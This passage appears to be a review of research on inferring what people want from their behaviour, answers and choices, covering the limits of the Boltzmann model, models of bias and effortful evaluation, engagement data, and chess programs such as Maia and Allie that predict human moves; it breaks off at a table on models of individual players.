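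If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a machine could conclude that she likes the product or that the advertisement overrode what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that either explanation can fit everything she does, whether or not she sees the advertisement.

### Mistakes or unseen reasons

Economists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, and they usually deal with it by assuming that people don't make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, each person chooses whatever maximizes her expected reward over time. When two people in the same observed situation choose differently, as they often do, economists using these models attribute the difference to reasons that each person can see and researchers can't, rather than to mistakes.

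Formally, the reward for an action is the sum of a part that depends on the observed situation and a random shock that only the chooser knows. If the shocks follow the bell-like type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match the form of the Boltzmann model. Researchers then look for the rewards, beliefs and degree of patience that make the recorded choices most probable.

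So the same formula can describe a person who makes random errors or one who makes none, and the difference matters to a machine meant to help her. Suppose tea is worth 1 to someone on average and coffee 0, and she picks tea 73% of the time. If she picks coffee by mistake, her choices are worth 0.73 on average, and a machine that always brought her tea would make her better off by 0.27. If she picks coffee only on days when she prefers it, her choices are worth ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31, on average, and the same machine would make her worse off by 0.31. The machine could not tell the two cases apart from her choices alone, however many it recorded.

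The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay offer a third reading. They derive the same formula for someone who must spend effort to learn about her options and decides how much to learn. She sometimes picks the worse option because learning more would have taken too much effort.

Behaviour alone also may not separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella when the chance of rain multiplied by her dislike of getting wet is more than 1. She takes it if her dislike is 6 and she thinks the chance is 20%, and also if her dislike is 2 and she thinks the chance is 60%. Economists often separate beliefs from preferences by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If it rains on 20% of days but she thinks the chance is 60%, an economist who makes this assumption will mistake her false belief for a strong dislike of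 getting wet.

Assuming that people are rational still lets researchers answer questions that they couldn't answer by summarising past behaviour. Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there was little evidence of what Danes would do if the taxes fell. Researchers inferred what car buyers wanted from how they behaved under the high taxes. They then calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. The claim that most citizens would be better off assumes that people's choices showed what they wanted.

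### Learning the errors from data

A machine could try to learn what kinds of mistakes people make, instead of assuming that they make none or only random ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that had learned that people underestimate how long their work will take could tell whether he wanted to finish earlier or even later, while one that assumes random errors could not.

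Because of the impossibility result, researchers who wanted to infer a person's goals from her behaviour had to add assumptions. They first assumed that she plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, since she could be pursuing the opposite of what she wants in all of them. So they tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they assumed that she was close to optimal, so the machine's model of how she plans started out near-optimal and was then adjusted to fit the data. In the other, the machine was given her goals in some of the tasks, learned how she plans from those, and then inferred her goals in the rest.

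The researchers tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around small grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One was a perfect planner, five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. The machine received 8,000 examples of behaviour and, in the second version, the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards that each method inferred, as a share of the greatest possible reward.

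| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the person is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting near-optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Exact planning, assuming near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model. The first four methods represent the planner with a neural network, which only approximates planning. When an exact calculation replaced the network, the rewards inferred for the perfect planner earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the methods that learn. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the gain from learning people's biases, which seems too pessimistic because the comparison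 covers only the one person for whom the exact method's assumption was right. Over all 12 people, the exact method did worse than both learning methods, and the rewards it inferred for the noisy version of the perfect planner earned only 9%.

They also ran the first version without the near-optimal start, so nothing steered the machine away from absurd explanations. The rewards it inferred were useless and earned about 3%. Yet this version was better than the other methods at predicting what the simulated people would do when the walls moved. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal. A machine that chose the model with the best predictions would therefore have picked the one with the worst account of what people wanted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

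All of these people were simulated, so the researchers knew their goals exactly. To use the more successful version with real people, someone would have to know for certain what those people wanted in thousands of tasks.

### Resource rationality as a constraint

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry that a list of known biases will leave out important ones, and that a machine that learns biases without any constraint may learn the wrong ones. They suggest resource rationality as the constraint, so that the machine would treat biases as results of limited computation.

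Assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited computation, would exclude the planner that always finds the worst option, since it uses computation to make the person worse off. But it would not exclude a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. Under that combination, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and they do it without wasting any thought. So a machine that assumes resource rationality also has to assume something about what people could plausibly want.

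How much someone dislikes thinking about a choice can be hard to separate from how much he values the result. Suppose someone stops comparing phone contracts after ten minutes, although another hour would save him $30. He may find the work so tedious that an hour of it isn't worth $30 to him, or he may hardly mind the work and not care much about money. He would be much more grateful to a machine that did the comparison for him in the first case than in the second.

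Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The objection has less force if people learn many of their strategies, as Lieder and Griffiths believe, because a learned strategy may serve the person's goals rather than evolution's.

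### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's choice probabilities match the person's and grows as they differ.

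A machine can misread a person's goals even when she behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. In a simplified version of the original example, she sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the machine assumes that people who want high settings tend to choose them. She wants low settings but has an odd attraction to one tiny range near 0.9. The range is so narrow that this habit barely changes the overall probabilities of her choices. If the machine happens to see her choose only settings in that range, it will conclude that she wants high ones.

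Hong and colleagues prove that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, even a tiny inaccuracy in a machine's model of a person can cause a very large error in the rewards it infers. For any set of data, there is a possible person whose habit would produce such an error. The researchers think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the habit has to coincide exactly with what the machine observes.

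The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence.

This limit requires that enough evidence would point to a single reward function. It also requires strong log-concavity, which *c* measures. Roughly, this means that people's preference for an option does not switch back and forth as its reward steadily rises or falls. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues say that many natural biases satisfy this condition, though they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

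For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues give a formula for the greatest divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but this limit can be very loose. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With four possible actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 640 when a machine assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the true value is 0.95. The divergence could never be that large, so the limit is uninformative in this case.

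Their experiments are more reassuring. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Another program inferred the pad's position from this behaviour. Its model of the players at first assumed near-perfect piloting, and the researchers gradually made it more like the real players. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, and no small inaccuracy in the model led to a terrible inference.

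This is evidence that better models of people lead to better inferences, at least when only one number is unknown. It doesn't show how to find a better model of someone whose goal is unknown. Hong and colleagues knew where the pad was, so they could check how closely the program's model matched what people do when trying to land there. An observer who doesn't know the goal can only check whether some goal makes the model fit, and the reversed planner would pass that test perfectly.

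Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they find that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues prove their limit only for models that meet certain conditions, including that the evidence would identify the reward function.

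### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the machine observes them. But people often choose badly at first because they are still finding out what they like or how to get it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a machine that observes someone who is still learning, such as a film service whose customer tries several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. The customer knows how much she enjoyed each film, but the service only has a record of what she watched.

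One of the two kinds of learner considered is a no-regret learner, who may choose in any way as long as her average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The machine can then find out what she likes best simply by predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last. If enjoyment of a film runs from 0 to 1 and her total shortfall over 10,000 films is at most 100, a machine that picked films for her this way would have a total shortfall of at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

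But no method can guarantee to find out how much she likes everything else. The proof uses a customer who watches thrillers from the first night and never tries anything else. She may enjoy only thrillers, or she may enjoy every genre equally, and she has no regret in either case. Whichever the machine guesses, it may be wrong by the same amount on every later night. If thrillers then became unavailable, it would have no basis for choosing what to offer her.

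The other kind is a Boltzmann learner, who more often picks the options she currently estimates to be better, and whose estimates approach the truth over time. Her less frequent choices reveal how she ranks the alternatives, much as random errors did in the study by Chan and colleagues. The machine can infer how much she values each genre from how often she has picked it. If β is 1 and she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30), or 0.69, more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks as she learns, provided that she keeps picking every option often enough. The guarantee gets weaker the more rarely she picks her least favourite. They conjecture that a guarantee without this weakness exists for another measure, which compares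 the choice probabilities implied by the inferred rewards with those implied by the true rewards.

The guarantee for Boltzmann learners depends on knowing β and on the learner's estimates eventually becoming exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition fails for a person with limited rationality, who may never work out the true value of her options. If she gave up on westerns after one bad film, the machine would treat her false belief about them as a preference.

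## Asking people what they want

The film service could ask its customer why she never watches westerns. If she answers that the only one she saw was dull, the service learns that she avoids westerns because of a belief about them, and it can suggest a better western. Questions can also cover choices that a person never gets to make. The observer in the maze had to wait until the orange star was close enough for the traveller to see, but he could have asked her at any time which star she preferred.

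Corrections can reveal mistakes that a machine's questions would not have covered. *From Weights to Words* (2026) develops a way to put a preference model's inferences into ordinary language and then edit them. A customer who read that she "avoids films set in the past" could reply that she loves them and only dislikes gunfights.

Answers are a form of behaviour, so the proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors applies to them too. People also answer with limited time, memory and attention, so a machine that takes every answer at face value makes the same mistake as one that assumes people act perfectly.

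### Choosing the next question

To choose a question, a machine can calculate how much it expects to learn from the answer. The usual unit is the bit, which is what an observer gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The calculation is

expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer | what she wants).

H measures uncertainty. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about how she will answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew what she wanted, because people answer erratically. If a question has two possible answers and one has probability *p*, H is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

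*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that a choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information. It often gives much less. Suppose the film service thinks its customer is equally likely to prefer thrillers or comedies, and that she answers according to a Boltzmann model with β = 1. If her favourite is worth 5 more to her than the other, the question yields about 0.9 bits. If it is worth only 1 more, her answer is much less reliable and the question yields 0.16 bits. The service also learns little when it can already guess the answer. If it is 95% sure what she will say, it can gain at most 0.29 bits.

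The machine also has to consider how much effort its questions take to answer. Ranking 20 films could yield up to 61 bits, but if that takes a person ten minutes and choosing between two films takes five seconds, she could make 120 choices in the same time, for up to 120 bits. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports a user study in which people rated what a robot had learned from their answers. A robot that chose the questions it expected to be most informative was an estimated 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating as one that asked at random, though the difference was borderline significant. People found it slightly harder to answer on a sliding scale than in a simpler format, but the robot learned more from the scale.

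Sometimes people can't judge the options at all. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of how to teach skills to robots, asked people which of two robot behaviours was closer to a given target. Everyone answered correctly when the behaviours differed enough. When the two were very similar, people couldn't tell them apart about 60% of the time, and when they could, they were right a little over 80% of the time. If "can't tell" gives no information, a question about two such similar behaviours yields only about 0.11 bits.

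Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this difference in difficulty in *Comparing Comparisons*. They show people two pairs of options, ask which pair is easier to tell apart, and then ask for a preference within that pair only. People avoid the harder comparison, and their first answer also indicates how strong the preference is.

People who confidently answer questions about something they don't understand are harder to deal with. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that its model assumes people can recognise good behaviour, which is less true of people with less expertise. People may also judge a decision by its result. For example, someone who bought a lottery ticket and won made a poor decision that turned out well. The researchers suspect that the design of the question can influence whether people respond to the decision or the result.

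The value of a question also depends on what the machine can ask next. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so machines often choose whichever question looks best on its own.

### Proposals that people can judge

Assistants that edit text or computer code often learn what people want by proposing a change, which the user accepts or rejects. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study users who find some proposals hard to evaluate. A programmer may reject a large rewrite that would improve her program because checking it would take too long. In their model,

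P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ[Δ*V* − ρ*g*(*d*)])).

Δ*V* is how much better the change is by the user's own standards, and *d* is how far the proposed version is from the current one. The function *g* converts distance into difficulty, ρ is how strongly difficulty deters her, and κ is how decisively she responds. If ρ is zero, this is a Boltzmann choice between the old version and the new one. In the main experiments *g*(*d*) is *d*², so a change twice as large is four times as hard to evaluate.

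An assistant that ignores difficulty will misread rejections. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance that a programmer wants a rewrite, which is worth 4 to her if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't. She rejects it. With κ = 1 and no allowance for difficulty, the probability that she wanted it falls to 2%. If the assistant accounts for difficulty, with the rewrite 4 steps away and ρ = 0.3, the probability falls only to 41%, because she would probably have rejected it whether or not she wanted it.

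Rejections can also show how much difficulty matters to her. In one of the paper's examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and each step away from the current version adds 1 to a proposal's value. The last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how much a single response helps to estimate ρ.

| Distance | Value gained | Penalty for difficulty | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
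| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | under 0.1% | 0.3 |

The user can easily check a small change for almost any value of ρ, and she will almost certainly reject a huge one, so her response to either reveals little about ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one she will probably reject.

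Their assistant, PROSE-PLAN, keeps a probability for every combination of goal, ρ and κ. For each possible first proposal, it calculates how acceptance or rejection would change those probabilities and finds the best second proposal in each case. It then makes the first proposal with the highest expected value.

The researchers tested it with simulated users on two small maps. In the first, a short corridor leads to four branches, and the user wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant doesn't know which, and it can make five proposals. In the second, there are two goals, worth 5 and 4 to the user, and the assistant can make two proposals. She would accept either goal, so proposing one reveals little about which she prefers. On the way to each goal is a stopping point, worth 1 if it leads to her preferred goal and −3 otherwise, so her response to a proposed stopping point reveals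 much more. The table shows how often the user ended up at her preferred goal in 200 runs, when evaluation was difficult.

| Assistant | Four branches | Two goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposes at random | 9.5% | 42.5% |
| Proposes whatever seems most valuable, ignoring difficulty | 0% | not tested |
| The same, with a limit on distance | 0% | not tested |
| Plans one proposal, assuming a typical user | 20% | not tested |
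| Plans one proposal, learning the user's ρ and κ | 21.5% | 55% |
| Plans two, without anticipating what it will learn | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| Plans two, anticipating what it will learn (PROSE-PLAN) | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Plans two, knowing the user exactly | 99% | 99.5% |

On the first map, PROSE-PLAN did more than twice as well as the assistants that planned only one proposal ahead. Those assistants mostly proposed going straight to the end of a branch, which users rarely accepted. But the version that did not anticipate learning did even better. Zhu and colleagues explain that users' responses on this map are informative anyway, so planning for them is partly redundant. PROSE-PLAN's gain on this map therefore seems to come from planning two proposals ahead. When evaluation was easier, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage over the simpler assistants.

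The second map gives better evidence for anticipating what a response will reveal, though the researchers designed the map to require such anticipation. PROSE-PLAN always proposed a stopping point first. The benefit to the user was small, an average final value of 4.73 compared with 4.54, because even the wrong goal was worth 4. The simulated users responded exactly as the assistant's model assumed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people respond this way.

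### How the other options affect an answer

Even when each option is easy to judge, a person's answer can depend on what else is on the list. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. If the list also includes the London trip without coffee, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%. A Boltzmann model can't produce this increase, because in that model a new option only takes choices away from the others.

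Someone with fixed preferences could still choose this way. De Peuter and colleagues use a model from the psychologist Andrew Howes and others in which a person has only a rough idea of what each trip is worth to her, so she also compares the trips feature by feature. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and she treats that as some evidence that London with coffee is a good trip. She then picks the trip with the highest expected value. The exact calculation is too slow for learning preferences, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it.

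Their model predicted choices better than a Boltzmann model on all four of their human datasets, which covered hotels, cars, rented properties and voting districts. A rival method, which learns the effects of context from data without a theory of their cause, did better than their model at predicting which of two districts people would judge more compact. The researchers then compared the values that each method had inferred with rankings of districts that people had made separately. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their model scored 0.62, the rival 0.29 and the Boltzmann model 0.16. So the rival predicted people's answers better than their model did, but was worse at inferring the values behind them. This is only one test, with six sets of rankings, and it concerned people's judgements of compactness rather than what they want.

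### Preferences constructed while answering

A machine can correct for the effect of a list only if the person has a preference apart from the list. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) casts doubt on whether people have such preferences. In its experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a high chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often bid more for the other one. The researchers varied whether students bid as buyers or sellers, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

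Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| | Win | Lose | Average payoff | His three bids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points (35 in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose Bet B all three times and said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If he acted on them, a trader could sell him Bet A for 550 points, let him swap it for Bet B, and buy Bet B back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points.

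Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by anchoring. A person making a bid starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, whereas a person choosing between two bets has no obvious number to start from. If he could win 1,600, adjusting too little leaves his bid high, but if he could win 400, he hardly needs to adjust at all. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

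The student's answers were not random, so a machine could learn to predict that he would choose Bet B and bid about 570 for Bet A. But perhaps he had no preference between the bets until someone asked, and the form of the question then determined which one he formed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If someone has not yet done so, a machine with more computing power still cannot find a settled preference. It can only predict more accurately how that person would answer each form of the question.

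One reply is that the student did have a stable goal, which was to win points. The bets' average payoffs differ by just over 1 point, so this goal gives him little reason to prefer either one. A machine could tell him that and warn him about the trader. It could also treat his choices as his real preference and his bids as errors caused by anchoring. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that choosing has no comparable bias.

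Knowing a person's deeper goals helps less when those goals conflict. Someone who wants both a career abroad and a life near her parents may never have decided how much of one she would give up for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. If so, an exact trade-off reported by a machine would have no basis in the person's values.

The machine could also show the student that his answers conflict and ask which he would keep. The answer he endorses on reflection seems a better guide than his first bid, though he may be forming the preference only then. Whether that answer should be final is a question about standards.

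### What engagement data leave out

Online platforms can't interview every user, so they often infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A refill would probably be welcome if the bowl had held salad.

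In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Every item, such as a video, has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time. The considered self also decides whether to open the app.

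Suppose each video is worth 6 to a woman's considered self until she has had enough, and the time it takes is worth 1. If *q* is 0.5, she wants two videos on average. Her impulsive self then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more.

| *p* | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

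At 0.95 she would watch 21 videos per visit and end up 9 worse off, so she stays away. If a platform kept making its videos more compelling, her sessions would get longer until she suddenly quit.

A man whose *p* is 0.5 and whose *q* is 0.9 watches 11 videos on average, the same as the woman whose *p* is 0.9, but he wants ten of them and his net benefit is 49. In this model, swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform could not distinguish the two users by session length, however much data or computing power it had. It might be able to distinguish them by asking whether they were glad they had stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data can help a platform learn what kind of content it has.

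The platform in the model is run only to make users happy, so its mistake doesn't come from chasing advertising revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. They also warn against treating every appeal to impulse as harmful, since people can enjoy something impulsively and be glad of it later.

### Options beyond human concepts

The potato-chip eater understands what the host is offering, but Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent machine would have options that people could not have imagined and that do not fit human concepts well. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, as judged by the ants' own concepts.

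In one of his stories, these humans may study the world freely but may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. PROSE-PLAN proposes steps that the user can check, but this would not help here because ants can't evaluate any step towards making a drug. In another story, humans get a reward for killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

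In the story closest to inverse planning, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because an ant that understood such travel would have to be a very different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants.

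The argument applies only to a machine that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer accepts that many alignment researchers may have a more modest system in mind, such as one that greatly exceeds people in speed or engineering but not in everything. People can learn from explanations in a way that ants can't, and he finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI will keep extending what people understand. But he sees no basis for confidence that people could eventually understand everything important, and notes that after a century physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics.

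## Chess as a test: does a stronger player predict weaker ones better?

The best chess programs have been stronger than any human since about 2005, so chess can show how well a far more capable player predicts less capable ones. Researchers can check predictions against online games, of which people played more than a billion in 2019. Websites record every position, every move and the time left on each player's clock. A rating calculated from wins and losses measures each player's skill. On Lichess, a free chess website, the average rating is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

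### Strong programs and a program trained on people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested how often chess programs choose the move a person played. It used 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine groups of players rated from 1100 to 1900. It left out each side's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per group.

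Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. Websites usually weaken it for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, which is also a simple way to model a player with limited computation. The researchers tried every limit from 1 to 15 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers tested eight versions from different stages of its training.

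They also built their own program, Maia. Its neural network is similar to Leela's, but they trained it on human games to predict the next human move. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players of one rating level. The table shows the highest accuracy that some of the versions reached, and the group of players on which each version reached it.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
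| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

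Across all nine groups, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Stockfish always picks the move it calculates to be best, so how accurately it predicts a person depends largely on how well that person plays. Every version, including those with the shortest search, predicted strong players better than weak ones. Limiting the search makes Stockfish lose more games without making its mistakes more like those of human players.

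Greater strength helped a little. Among the Stockfish versions, the one that looked 15 moves ahead predicted almost every group best, even the weak players, presumably because weak players also find obvious good moves such as recapturing a piece. But it was only 2 percentage points more accurate than the version that looked 1 move ahead, and the one that looked 5 moves ahead was worse than either. Strength made more difference for Leela, whose weakest version still played almost at random. Even so, one fairly strong version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so its predictions weren't specific to any of those levels.

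Training on human games made a much larger difference. Maia's lowest accuracy, 46% when the 1900 version predicted 1100-rated players, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version on any group. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. The number of games can't explain this, since 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

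Maia predicts moves without search. Adding a small search, with ten simulated continuations per move, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. A loss that size would erase most of Maia's lead over the strongest Leela, so the lead depended on leaving out search as well as on training with human games. Search can reveal that a natural-looking move loses, which leads the program to reject a move that the person went on to play. Giving Maia the last six moves by each side, however, raised accuracy by 3 points. Those moves hardly affect which move is best, but they may show what the player has been planning.

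### Later models

Maia's nine versions were trained separately, so their predictions are not very consistent with one another. They might predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next will blunder, and players at the level above that will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In 27% of a sample of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with only 1% for the original Maia.

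*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the person did, and in 0.1% of the others.

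*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate to one another. The paper compares Maia-3 with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. For context, the table also includes GPT-3.5, an old language model not designed to play chess.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
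| Maia, version nearest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Larger models have predicted human moves only slightly better than smaller ones. The large Maia-3 has 16 times as many parameters as the small one and is 1.7 points more accurate. The small one is nearly as accurate as Allie, which is 70 times its size. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model made little difference, because the number of human games available was the main limit.

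Information about how the game has gone seems to help more. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters that uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and attributes the model's accuracy to this context rather than to scale.

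Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games that Leela had played against itself. This network raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. So the same design produced both the most accurate predictor of human moves in their comparison and a player far stronger than any person, depending on whose games it learned from.

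Nobody knows how much higher than 57% the accuracy could go. Suppose that 60% of players at some level choose one move in a position and 40% choose another. A perfect model of those players would still name the wrong move 40% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it ignores this natural variability in human decisions. A better test also checks how much probability the model gave to the move the person played.

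### When search helps

Search reduced Maia's accuracy but not Allie's. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, and it simulates about 50 continuations per move on average. Search raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points overall, and the gain came from players rated 2300 or higher. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had tested search only on weaker players, which may partly explain the difference.

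Search made much more difference when Allie played against people. Zhang and colleagues arranged 7,483 games with 2,412 players and set Allie to play at each opponent's level. Its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points with search and 127 without it. Against players rated 2500, it performed like a 2528-rated player with search and like a 2136-rated player without. A model can predict most of an expert's moves and still occasionally make a blunder that no expert would, which can lose the game but barely lowers the model's average accuracy.

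For the very strongest players, a chess engine's scores improve even prediction a good deal. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely in each position, had Stockfish score them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. By a standard measure based on the probability given to the move actually played, the adjusted probabilities were less than 1% better for players rated 2500 to 2800 and 22% better for players above 3000. In fast games by players above 3000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Training the network on the same data without Stockfish's scores showed that most of the gain above 2800 came from the scores.

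This is a preprint by a single author, and the top group contained only 105 people. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Those accounts had supplied between 76% and 98% of the data in the group above 3000. Any undetected cheats using chess programs would make Stockfish look better at predicting people than it is. The network received no scores for players below 2500, so the experiment didn't test whether the scores would help with ordinary players.

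Still, both studies suggest that calculation helps a machine predict people who calculate well. This fits the idea from inverse planning that an observer needs to plan about as far ahead as the person it is watching.

### Models of one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 players to predict that player's moves. On average, these personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general Maia for each player, but only for players with many recorded games.

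| Games by the player | Nearest general Maia | Personal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
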